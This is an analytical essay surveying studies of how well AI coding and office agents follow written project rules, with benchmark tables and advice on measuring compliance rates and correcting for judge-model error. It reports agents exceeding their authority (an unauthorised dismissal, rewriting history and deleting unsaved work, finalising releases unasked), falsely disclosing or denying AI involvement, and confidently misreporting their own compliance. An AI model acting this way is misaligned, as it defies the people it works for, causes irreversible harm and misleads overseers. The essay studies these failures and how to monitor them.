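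Most project rules concern the quality of the work, and limiting what an agent can reach won't make it write better code. In the 481 public CLAUDE.md files that Yan studied, a language model classed only 870 of 4,661 rule-like statements as related to security. Of the security rules, only about 4–16% had a matching built-in control in Claude Code, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, Claude Code can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but its built-in controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because they can't search a commit for secrets.

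A team can enforce more than those percentages suggest. Yan left out hooks and everything outside Claude Code, including the database permissions that best enforce R4. The count also excludes rules unrelated to security, such as R1, which a deny rule for npm would largely enforce. But access limits can't enforce R2 and R3, because the agent has to edit interface code and report on its work to do its job.

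Supporters of access limits can accept all this, because they propose gates only for rules where one lapse could do serious damage. The shop would put R4 behind a gate and leave R2 and R3 to written guidance, checks and review. However, it is hard to know in advance which actions are dangerous. Dhuri acknowledges that his gate worked because he could list each boundary beforehand. A read-only account on the live database would stop the agent from deleting orders, but the agent could still copy them to a public website unless the team had also thought to restrict its network access.

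## How often agents follow project rules

How much weight each of the four views deserves depends on how often agents comply and what goes wrong when they don't. If agents nearly always follow a rule once they have read it, a team can concentrate on writing good rules and making sure agents load them. But if agents read a rule and break it anyway, better wording won't help much, and the team needs a check, a reviewer or a gate.

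Measured compliance rates range from 0% to 100%, and the type of rule affects them more than almost anything else. In the largest test, agents followed about 57% of the applicable rules when they had to look the rules up, and about 66% when the researchers supplied them. Averages like these can hide large differences between rules. Voria and colleagues studied agents' commits in real projects and found that agents complied more often than not, but that the instructions split sharply into those agents followed consistently and those they never followed.

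### Compliance and task success on 500 bug fixes

The largest test is SWE-CC, a benchmark that Dang and colleagues built from their 823 rules. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug in one of the 12 projects. The agent must fix the bug and package the fix as a contribution, with commits and a pull-request description. Programs then examine the session record and the contribution, and mark each of the project's rules as followed, broken or not applicable.

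Four models worked through the tasks in two open-source harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, under two conditions, for a total of 8,000 runs. In the first condition, the prompt gave the web address of the project's contributor documents and told the agent to consult them before starting. In the second, the prompt told the agent to read a local file that listed the rules. Each cell below gives the mini-SWE-agent figure first and the OpenHands figure second.

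| Model | Tasks solved, agent looks up the rules | Rules followed, agent looks them up | Rules followed, rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6%, 86.6% | 51.8%, 55.3% | 67.6%, 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80.2%, 78.4% | 53.9%, 56.3% | 65.3%, 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.4%, 94.4% | 61.3%, 63.8% | 67.7%, 71.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.6%, 76.2% | 55.9%, 57.2% | 56.9%, 62.4% |

When agents had to look up the rules, they broke 43.1% of the applicable ones on average. Supplying the rules raised compliance by 8.75 percentage points and changed the share of solved tasks by no more than two points for any model. Task success is a poor guide to compliance. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked first on both and solved about 94% of the tasks, but it still broke more than a third of the rules. Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest tasks, yet it followed more rules than GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.7 Flash when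 the agents had to look them up.

One group of rules accounts for much of the 43.1% violation rate. Most of the 12 projects have rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as requiring contributors to disclose which tools they used. These rules apply to almost every task, and agents followed only 15–21% of them in the first condition. Based on Dang and colleagues' counts for each category, this group accounts for roughly 39% of all violations, and agents broke about a third of the remaining rules.

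Some of those violations were unavoidable. Eighteen of the 823 checks concern a human contributor, such as whether a person has certified that they read and understood the change. An agent working alone can't truthfully certify this, so these checks can return "broken" or "not applicable" but never "followed".

Most of the checks are also approximate, because the documentation leaves some room for interpretation. One check, for example, tests whether a commit message is in the past tense by looking for verbs that end in "-ed" or appear on a list of irregular forms. But using only the 294 exact checks changes no compliance rate by more than 4.7 points, and it raises the average gain from supplying the rules to nearly 13 points.

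Among the runs that solved the task, 50.3% of violations happened before the agent packaged its final commit. Dang and colleagues give the example of not running the test suite before committing, which is close to R3. Someone who read only the finished patch would miss all of these violations. The figure probably overstates how often agents skipped a step, because the benchmark's labelling guide also includes rules about disclosing how the work was done in this group.

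### When the agent never reads the rule

An agent can't deliberately follow a rule it hasn't seen. Although the prompt told agents to consult the contributor documents, they tried to open one in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved any of the rules in 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off long output or the agent mishandled unusual characters. In OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved rules in 43.2% of runs, but Kimi K2.5 did so in only 0.6%.

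Agents check the rules even less often when nobody tells them to. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* tests agents on RepoComplianceBench, a benchmark of 106 issues from 49 repositories with written policies on AI contributions. In the unaided condition, each agent received the project and the issue, as in ordinary use. Agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of the 347 runs where the harness had not already loaded the rule. They committed 242 of their 248 violations without opening it.

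This is the easiest cause to fix. The shop's four rules are in AGENTS.md, so the agent doesn't have to find them. A team whose rules are in CONTRIBUTING.md or on a documentation site has more to gain from fixing it. Agents don't always read a file, even when directly told to. In mini-SWE-agent, Kimi K2.5 opened the supplied list of rules in only 42.6% of runs, which helps to explain why its compliance rose by just one point.

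Showing agents a project's rules helps most with rules they would not otherwise follow. When Dang and colleagues supplied the rules, compliance with commit rules rose from about 60% to 87% in mini-SWE-agent and from 63% to 90% in OpenHands. Django, for example, requires past-tense commit messages that end in a full stop. An agent is unlikely to write them that way by default but can easily do so once told. Compliance with programming style rules was already 84% and rose by less than two points, because models tend to write conventional code without a reminder.

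Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to distinguish cases where a model follows a rule from cases where it would have done the same thing anyway. They reran tasks with a rule withheld and recorded what nine models did by default. Then they tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks with the rules in context. The models followed 72.1–85.9% of all the rules, but only 66.1–78.6% of those that went against default behaviour. Every model did worse on the rules that went against default behaviour, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

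The direction of that result is more reliable than the rates. A judge model was involved in 86.8% of the verdicts, and when Huang and colleagues tried a different judge on a small sample, the two judges agreed only 62.1% of the time. But among the verdicts that ordinary programs could produce, the gap also appeared for every model and averaged 13 points. If an agent tends to use pnpm anyway, a high compliance rate on R1 is weak evidence that it would obey a rule it was less inclined to follow.

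### When the agent misreads the rule

In the second SWE-CC condition, agents opened the rules file in 91.6% of runs, and nearly all of its text reached the model. They still broke about a third of the applicable rules. Agents must have read at least some of these rules before breaking them. They may have misunderstood a rule or misjudged the facts it depends on, as Codex CLI did when it read Dhuri's rules file too strictly.

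*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 65 tasks that cover office work rather than coding. Its agents face a similar problem to coding agents, because the rules on what they may do are in a document that the request may barely mention. Each task places an agent in an invented company with files, email, chat and other services, where it must handle a routine request according to an expert-written handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Programs then check whether the agent did what the handbook required and avoided what it prohibited.

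In one finance task, the handbook required a manager's approval for certain items over $5,000. A junior analyst had approved his own $7,500 item. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the item, found the approval message and looked up five employees to find out who had posted the message. It then confused the analyst with the company's financial controller and cleared the item. The model had the right rule and found every fact it needed, so a clearer handbook would probably not have helped.

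Panavas and colleagues tested 30 configurations of 20 models, running each task four times. A run passed only if it met every criterion, and a task has 12.7 criteria on average. The best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of runs, and no other developer's model exceeded 23.5%. Under this scoring, even an agent that met each criterion 92% of the time would pass only about 35% of runs if its failures were independent. When the researchers allowed one failed criterion, Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9% to about 46%.

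The strict score counts ordinary mistakes, such as a missing spreadsheet column, as well as prohibited actions, so it isn't a compliance rate. It's still a reasonable measure for work in which one missed approval spoils the result, such as a deletion under R4.

### When the task outweighs the rule

The most worrying failures occur when an agent has the rule, apparently understands it and breaks it anyway. RepoComplianceBench provides the clearest evidence because its four types of rule make different demands: refusing to contribute, disclosing that an AI did the work, running the required checks, and handing a particular step to a person.

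Yang and colleagues tested four pairings of harness and model. Besides the unaided condition, they tried three ways to improve compliance:

- **Reminder:** one sentence in AGENTS.md says that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's policy.
- **Quotation:** AGENTS.md contains the exact words of the rule.
- **Feedback:** after an unaided run that broke the rule, one message names the rule and asks the agent to correct its submission.

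The table shows the share of runs that complied. The feedback rows include runs that had already complied unaided.

| What the rule asks | Help given | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse | reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Refuse | quotation | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
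| Refuse | feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose | unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclose | reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| Disclose | quotation | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Disclose | feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Verify | unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Verify | reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| Verify | quotation | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Verify | feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
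| Hand off | unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand off | reminder, quotation | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| Hand off | feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Disclosure improved for three of the four agents when they saw the rule. Verification improved only with feedback, although the paper's abstract says that reminders and quotations helped with both. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4% of unaided runs, and in all 27 runs in which a message pointed out the omission. A `Stop` hook for R3 would work in much the same way, so this is good evidence for automated checks. However, the scoring was lenient, because an agent passed if it ran any of the required checks, even if that check failed.

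Feedback was less effective at making disclosures true. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, a competitor's model. In other runs, agents ticked a box in the pull-request form stating that no AI had been involved. A check that looked only for a completed disclosure would have passed these false ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harness should fill in the model's name, since it already has that information.

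An agent can follow a disclosure or verification rule by writing the missing line or running the missing command, and still deliver its fix. A refusal or handoff rule requires it to abandon the fix or leave part of it to someone else, and agents hardly improved on these rules. After a message that quoted the ban and asked them to withdraw, GPT-5.5 withdrew none of its 30 contributions and Sonnet 4.6 withdrew 7 of 30. Because the message quoted the rule, failure to find it can't explain why the agents didn't comply.

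Yang and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks and never for stopping. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also claim that more capable models resist withdrawing contributions more strongly, but their data can't support this. The two Codex agents, which share a harness, withdrew 0 of 30 and 2 of 30 contributions, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

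These results don't transfer directly to R4. In the refusal tests, somebody asked the agent to fix a bug in a project that bans AI contributions, so the agent could obey the project only by refusing the whole request. At the shop, the same team writes the rule and assigns the work, and an agent can ask about one deletion and still finish the rest. The handoff rules are closer to R4, but each agent was tested on them in only 9 or 10 runs. An agent that complied in none of nine runs could still have a true compliance rate as high as 34%. In Dhuri's test of a destructive shortcut, by contrast, agents asked a person first in 19 of 30 runs.

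One of the human-resources tasks in *HANDBOOK.md* is a closer match for R4. The handbook required written authorisation from one of two named people before anyone began an involuntary dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of the two sent an email ordering an employee's immediate dismissal. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and went ahead. This is one hand-picked task, so it can't be used to estimate the overall rate, but it shows that an agent can perform the check a rule requires and then ignore the result.

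A restraint rule is harder to follow than a prohibition such as "Do not use npm" because obeying it may leave the task unfinished. An agent that can't use npm can use pnpm and carry on. Prohibitions in general don't seem to be harder to follow than requirements. In *Harness-IF*, models broke 20.8% of the rules that forbade something or set an upper limit, and 23.8% of those that required something or set a minimum.

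### When the rule fades during a long session

An agent may follow a rule at first and stop later. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent instructed to run the tests after every edit. It does so for the first few turns, then stops, even though the instruction is still in its context. The developers say they saw such lapses consistently in sessions with more than 15 tool calls, but they give no failure rate.

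In McMillan's controlled study, compliance with his comment rule also fell as the agent wrote more functions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that some models, most of them now old, gradually stopped obeying formatting prohibitions in long conversations but still met formatting requirements.

If this is the cause, a team should repeat the rule at the right moment rather than rewrite it. The terminal agent's harness inserted short reminders when the agent seemed likely to need them. Its developers found that agents complied noticeably more often when the reminder arrived as a user message than as a system message. They also limited the reminders, because a model that gets them constantly may start to ignore them too. A hook could remind the shop's agent of R3 after its last edit, when the reminder would be most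 useful.

### What developers complain about in real sessions

Benchmarks can't show how often each cause matters in ordinary work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The developers had published their session logs or agreed to public logging. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded episodes the evidence didn't support, which left 16,118. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

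The table shows the share of episodes that involved each kind of failure, and an episode can involve more than one kind. Some agents worked inside a code editor, usually with the developer following along, and others ran from the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks.

| Failure | All | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
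| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

These figures are shares of complaints, not compliance rates. Nobody counted how often agents followed a constraint, and the figures leave out violations that developers fixed without complaining. Many of the constraints were also requests made in the chat rather than lines in a rules file. Still, broken constraints were the most common complaint, ahead of faulty code, and made up about half of the complaints about command-line agents.

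Tang and colleagues attributed 73.7% of the broken constraints to a failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received. Lost context accounted for only 4.3% of all episodes. This suggests that most of these agents had seen the instruction. It doesn't show whether they put the task ahead of the instruction or the instruction's influence had faded, because the largest category was used for cases with no more specific explanation. The model that assigned the causes matched the human experts' labels only 72% of the time.

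In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. In 11 episodes, or 0.07%, the agent did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent exceeded its explicit authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation, or by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. R4 exists for cases like these, which are too rare to affect an average compliance rate much.

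Only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of those, the agent corrected its work after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself unprompted. Nobody is there to object during an unattended overnight session, so the low rate of serious damage in this sample may not apply to such sessions.

Agents' own reports don't solve the problem, since the agent misreported its work in more than a fifth of the episodes. Panavas and colleagues found that in nearly every failed run they read, the agent ended by confidently claiming it had complied. In a medical task, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request without opening a laboratory report that had expired the day before, then claimed to have followed the procedure strictly. A team that measures compliance with R3 by asking the agent whether it ran the tests will overestimate compliance.

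### Which models these results cover

The evidence on refusal and handoff covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Dang and colleagues tested some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and again found that agents seldom made the required AI disclosures, but they didn't measure refusals separately. Huang and colleagues studied 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Tang and colleagues couldn't compare models because most of their logs don't record which one the developer used. None of these studies includes a model released in September 2026 or later.

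Newer models may do considerably better. When Panavas and colleagues released their benchmark in June 2026, no model passed more than 25% of runs, but Claude Fable 5 reached 36.2% on the July leaderboard. In the real sessions, complaints per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. But broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of those complaints, which may mean that agents have improved faster at writing code than at following instructions.

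### An experiment that would separate the causes

No study so far has varied all four causes on the same rules. An experiment could do so with the shop's project, current models in their usual harnesses, and an imitation database that nobody minds losing. For each of the four rules, the researchers would:

1. Run the tasks without the rule, to learn what each agent does by default.
2. Run them with the rule in AGENTS.md and confirm that it loaded. Any remaining violations can't result from a rule the agent never received.
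3. Copy the session just before the rule applies. In the copy, ask the agent what the rule says and whether it applies now, while the original session continues undisturbed. A wrong answer suggests that the agent misread the rule or lost track of it.
4. Place the moment when the rule applies early in some sessions and late in others, and repeat the rule just before that moment in half of each group. If the reminder helps mainly in the late group, the rule had faded.
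5. Vary the cost of obeying. In half the tasks, the agent can follow the rule and still finish. In the other half, it has to stop and wait for a person. If agents describe the rule correctly but break it mostly in the second half, the task outweighed it.

People who didn't design the tasks should write the checks, and each combination would need far more runs than the 9 or 10 used for the current handoff figures. If reminders brought compliance with R4 close to 100%, there would be a much stronger case for written guidance that the harness delivers at the right time. If agents stated R4 correctly and deleted the data anyway, it would be hard to justify adding more guidance.

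If an agent asked for approval in all 300 cases where R4 applied, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it breaks the rule less than about 1% of the time. That rate would be low enough for R1, but for R4 the shop would still have good reason to keep its agent's database account read-only.

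## What a compliance rate measures

Suppose an agent works through 200 sessions. A rule applies in 40 of them, and the agent follows it in 30. A dashboard that counts the other 160 sessions as compliant will show 190 in 200, or 95%. Counting only the sessions where the rule applies gives 30 in 40, or 75%. If the agent runs 400 sessions next month and again follows the rule in 30 of the 40 where it applies, the rate on the dashboard will rise to 97.5%, while the rate for applicable sessions will still be 75%.

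For each rule, then:

compliance rate = cases followed / (cases followed + cases broken)

The violation rate is the remainder, here 25%. Before calculating either rate, a team has to decide what counts as one case, when the rule applies, and what to do with cases that nobody can judge. Each decision can change the result by many percentage points.

### What counts as one case

McMillan tested his `@tracked` comment rule by counting functions. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, used the same comment but counted sessions. A session complied only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment, and they left out sessions in which the agent touched no Python function. Counting sessions gives lower rates. If lapses were independent, an agent that adds the comment to 95% of functions would comply in only about 60% of ten-function sessions.

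The right unit depends on the harm. One npm command is enough to create a second version list, so the shop can count sessions for R1. For R4, a case should be one intended deletion, however many times the agent retries the command, because approval for one deletion doesn't cover the next.

Tsuchida and colleagues added four wordings of the rule to the rules files of 86 tasks from 10 projects. They ran each task three times per wording. The table shows the share of sessions that complied.

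| Model and harness | Direct instruction | Instruction with a reason | "If you add or modify..." | "Never add or modify... without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

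Compliance with the same requirement therefore ranged from 0% to 78%. The "if" wording did worse than the first two in all three pairings where wording made a significant difference. Giving a reason raised compliance for gpt-oss-120b, lowered it for Sonnet 5 and made no difference for Opus 5. Tsuchida and colleagues wrote only one sentence per style, so the particular sentence may matter more than the style. Either way, wording affects compliance, as the model and the project did in McMillan's study. The shop's redrafted R1 includes a reason, so the shop would have to test whether that helps its own agent.

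### When the rule applies and when nobody can tell

An agent can raise its compliance rate by doing less. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a one-line commit with no pull-request text triggers 6 rules and follows all 6, for a rate of 100%. A fuller contribution with a description and a release note triggers 24 rules and follows 23, for a rate of 96%, but most maintainers would prefer it. Dang and colleagues therefore also report a triggering rate, which is the share of a project's rules that applied at all. Of their 823 rules, 304 did not apply in any of the 8,000 runs, so the benchmark provides no evidence on whether agents would follow them.

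In other cases the rule applies but the evidence is missing. A check may need a file that doesn't parse, or a test result that nobody stored. Dang and colleagues leave these cases out of the compliance rate, which is reasonable as long as there are few of them, but there were many for their code-quality rules. In mini-SWE-agent, when agents had to look up the rules, only 1,453 of 5,385 applicable cases received a verdict, and agents had complied in about 41% of those. The true rate could be anywhere from about 11%, if the agents broke the rule in every unjudged case, to about 84%, if they followed it in every one. A team should report the number of unjudged cases so that readers can work out this range.

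### The study of 6,541 real commits

Voria and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to measure compliance in ordinary projects. They collected 621 versions of rules files from public repositories, and 6,541 commits made by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI Codex in 268 repositories. They matched each commit with the version of the rules file in force at the time. They used a small language model to extract candidate instructions from the files, then kept only those they could test.

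| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidate instructions | 14,902 |
| Stated explicitly | 10,324 |
| Also describe something an agent can do | 8,726 |
| Also leave a trace in files or commits | 6,552 |
| Have an accepted checking script | 4,123 |
| Apply to at least one commit | 2,053 |

A coding model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten test examples for each instruction. Each example paired an invented commit that followed the instruction with one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two examples and a second script largely agreed with it. They ran the accepted scripts on every commit that touched a relevant type of file, which gave 18,594 verdicts.

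Only 13.8% of the candidate instructions reached the last row, and they aren't a random selection. Instructions such as "run the linter" drop out because they leave no trace in the files. R3 and R4 would drop out for the same reason, while R2 would probably stay in. The results therefore mostly describe artefact rules. Security instructions were also harder to check, with 48.5% getting an accepted script compared with 62.9% overall. The figure of 6,552 is probably too high. When a researcher reviewed 84 of the files by hand, only 27.7% of the genuine instructions met all three criteria, compared with the model's estimate of 44.0% for the whole collection.

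### Why 59.8% describes almost no rule

Voria and colleagues calculated a compliance rate for each of the 2,053 instructions. The mean of these rates was 59.8%, but the median was 100%. Agents followed 1,116 instructions (54.4%) in every applicable commit, 766 (37.3%) in none, and 171 (8.3%) in some but not all.

According to these data, an agent will probably follow a given rule every time or not at all, although the mean alone might suggest that it follows each rule about three times in five. A general reminder might suit a team whose agents occasionally forget each rule, but a team whose agents ignore a third of the rules completely needs to find out which ones. Checking a few rules isn't enough, because a team that picked three of these instructions at random would have about a 25% chance of picking none that agents never follow.

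Small samples account for some of the split. The median instruction applied to three commits, and the 540 instructions that applied to just one could only have rates of 0% or 100%. But chance can't explain most of the split. If every instruction had a true compliance rate of 60% and applied to five independent commits, fewer than 9% would have rates of 0% or 100%. Among the 819 instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86.2% had such rates.

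Faulty scripts are a more serious explanation. A single script checks every commit for a given instruction, so a fault in it can produce the same wrong result every time, no matter how many commits it checks. The scripts also examined whole files instead of only the lines the agent had changed. If a file already contained a forbidden import and the agent edited other parts of the file ten times, the scripts could record ten violations against the agent for an import someone else had added.

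### Which way the checks err

A researcher compared 94 accepted scripts with the instructions they were supposed to test and judged 67 (71.3%) faithful. Given the sample size, the true share could be about 61% to 79%. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. If a rule said to name test files after the module, "for example `cart.test.ts`", a script might accept only that exact name. This fault makes agents look less compliant than they are.

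Other scripts were too lenient. Of the 4,123 accepted scripts, 62.3% returned "followed" for a commit that touched no relevant files, because they looked for a violation and found none. Voria and colleagues excluded most such commits by matching file types, but the match is loose. A commit that changes any TypeScript file would count as applicable to R2, even if the file has nothing to do with the interface. Counting these irrelevant commits makes agents look more compliant than they are.

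Voria and colleagues at one point call their non-compliance figure a lower bound, since lenient scripts can only hide violations. But strict scripts can flag violations that didn't happen, and elsewhere they accept that they can't tell which error is larger. They also don't report how many of the 766 never-followed instructions had faulty scripts. I trust the finding that compliance differs sharply between rules, but not the exact figure of 37.3%. Reading a random hundred of those 766 scripts, along with the commits they checked, would do much to settle how accurate that figure is.

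Other studies have had faulty checks too. Two reviewers accepted an estimated 87.2% of Dang and colleagues' checks, and most of the rest applied a rule too widely. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri's programs flagged 31 places in the agents' code as possible bugs. He read each one without knowing which condition it came from, and all 31 were false alarms.

### Correcting a rate for a checker's errors

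If a team knows how often its checker is wrong, it can correct the measured rate. Suppose a judge model reads 300 randomly chosen sessions in which the shop's agent reported a task done, and flags 75 (25%) as violations of R3. In earlier tests, the judge caught 80% of violations (its sensitivity) and passed 95% of compliant cases (its specificity).

Let v be the true violation rate. The flagged cases consist of the violations that the judge catches and the compliant cases that it wrongly flags:

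0.25 = 0.80 × v + 0.05 × (1 − v)

Solving for v gives:

v = (0.25 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75 = 26.7%

The counts confirm this. A rate of 26.7% means 80 violations in 300 sessions. The judge catches 64 of them and wrongly flags 11 of the 220 compliant sessions, which makes 75 flags. Rogan and Gladen published the general formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for judge models:

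true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For this judge, the switch happens at a true rate of 20%.

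The corrected figure is also less certain than it looks, because the team only estimated the judge's error rates. If the team tested the judge on 50 known violations and 100 known compliant cases, the method that Lee and colleagues recommend would give a 95% interval for the violation rate of about 18% to 36%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from about 20% to 30%. Having the same judge read more sessions can narrow the interval only so far. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a less accurate judge and unlimited cases for it to read, the researchers would still need about 200 human-labelled cases to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide.

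People should label those cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the sample must include cases that the judge passed. If violations are rare, the team can collect extra ones for the test, because the formula uses separate accuracy figures for violations and compliant cases.

The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. Sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1, the sum that random guessing would achieve. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate becomes unstable as the sum approaches 1. If a judge caught 60% of violations and passed 50% of compliant cases, a change of one percentage point in the flagged rate would move the corrected rate by ten points. The correction also works badly for rare violations. If the judge in the R3 example flagged 4% of sessions, the formula would return −1.3%. For a rule like R4, people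 should read every flagged case instead of relying on the formula.

Finally, the formula assumes that the judge has the same error rate on the new cases as on the labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, used 164 labelled pairs to correct a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and lists this assumption as a limitation. For the shop, the assumption might fail if a new model describes its test runs differently.

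### What zero violations can rule out

Suppose the shop's agent had 30 chances to break R4 last quarter and asked for approval every time. If its true violation rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)^30. With a true rate of 5%, that chance is 21%, so a clean record would be unsurprising.

To find an upper bound, the team looks for the rate at which a clean record becomes too unlikely to believe. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so:

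(1 − p)^30 = 0.025, which gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/30) = 11.6%

The clean record is therefore consistent with the agent breaking R4 in up to about one case in nine. Since a rate can't go below zero, a team may reasonably put the whole 5% error allowance at the upper end, which lowers the bound to 9.5%. The report should state which bound it uses. With the one-sided bound, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean cases, and few teams will see that many deletions.

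The bound also depends on the cases being independent. If the 30 deletions came from three sessions, and within a session the agent tends to ask either every time or never, the team has closer to three cases than 30. The two-sided bound for zero violations in three cases is 71%.

The checker must also be able to find violations. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. People found 23 defects in a set of 100 conversations, but the automated quality gate failed none of those conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote 114 notes about problems with confirmations or the contents of the basket, but its scoring form had no category for them, so it filed 113 under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores anyway. It failed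 a conversation only when the agent crashed, stopped responding or failed a fixed test.

Zhang and colleagues work for the company that built the agent, and it is an ordering agent rather than a coding agent, but the mistake would be easy to repeat. If the shop's check on R4 writes its findings to a field that the monthly report doesn't include, the report will show zero violations whatever the agent does. Correcting for checker error can't help, since there are no flags to correct. To detect this, the team has to feed the system a known violation and see whether it appears in the report.

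### Severity, attempts and completed violations

Many dashboards would combine the four rules into one score. Here are two invented months at the shop.

| | R1 broken | R4 broken | Combined compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 10 of 100 | 1 of 2 | 89.2% |
| June | 5 of 100 | 2 of 2 | 93.1% |

The score improved in June, although the agent made every deletion without approval. R1 applies fifty times as often as R4, so R1 determines the score.

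Weighting the violations can make the total show that June was worse. If the team counts each R4 violation as 50 points and each R1 violation as 1, the total rises from 60 points in May to 105 in June. But the weights are a judgement, and any weight below 5 for R4 would again make June look better. The harm also varies within a rule, since emptying a scratch table is much less serious than deleting the live orders. A weighted total may help a team decide whether to work on R1 or R2 first. For R4, I think the team should instead list each violation with the database, the number of rows affected and whether anyone could restore them.

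Teams should also count attempts separately from completed violations. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the gate blocked all five attempts to cross a boundary, so the rate of completed violations behind the gate was zero with or without the rules file. If a team installed a gate and then reported only completed violations, its agent would seem to comply better even if its behavior hadn't changed. In Dhuri's 45 runs without a gate, forbidden requests reached the imitation service in 7, and the service refused them in 3 of those. A count of damage would omit those three runs even though the agent attempted a violation in each.

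### Comparing months and models

A compliance rate can change just because the agents are given different work. In OpenHands, agents that had to look up the rules followed 84.2% of Dang and colleagues' programming-style rules but only 20.6% of their rules on AI-assisted contributions. If programming-style rules made up 80% of the applicable cases and contribution rules made up 20%, the overall rate would be about 71%. With equal shares, it would be about 52%. A manager who saw this 19-point drop might blame a new model, even though the agents followed each group of rules as often as before.

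The same problem affects comparisons between agents. In Voria and colleagues' data, the average instruction had a compliance rate of 66.0% with Copilot, 52.2% with Claude Code and 51.2% with Codex. Copilot still leads Claude Code when the researchers exclude instructions with few applicable commits. But the three agents worked in different projects with different kinds of instruction, and the researchers didn't adjust for this, so the figures don't show that a team would get better compliance by switching to Copilot.

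A team can avoid part of the problem by comparing one rule at a time. If it wants an overall figure, it can calculate the rate for each rule and combine the rates with the same weights every month. Neither method corrects for changes in the tasks a rule applies to. An agent that rarely breaks R3 on small fixes may break it often on large ones. The cleanest comparison is to run both models several times on the same set of tasks, in a copy of the project, with the same rules file and harness. The team also has to test the judge on both models' sessions, because it may miss more of one model's violations than the other's.

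### When people are rewarded for the score

Suppose the shop's managers tie a bonus to the compliance rate. The developers could earn it by writing rules that agents already follow, such as a ban on a tool nobody uses. They could narrow a rule's precondition to exclude difficult cases, or classify those cases as impossible to judge. They could delete R4, or keep the most error-prone work on a laptop that sends no records. None of this requires dishonesty, since a developer may be right to remove an ambiguous rule, and the rate will still go up.

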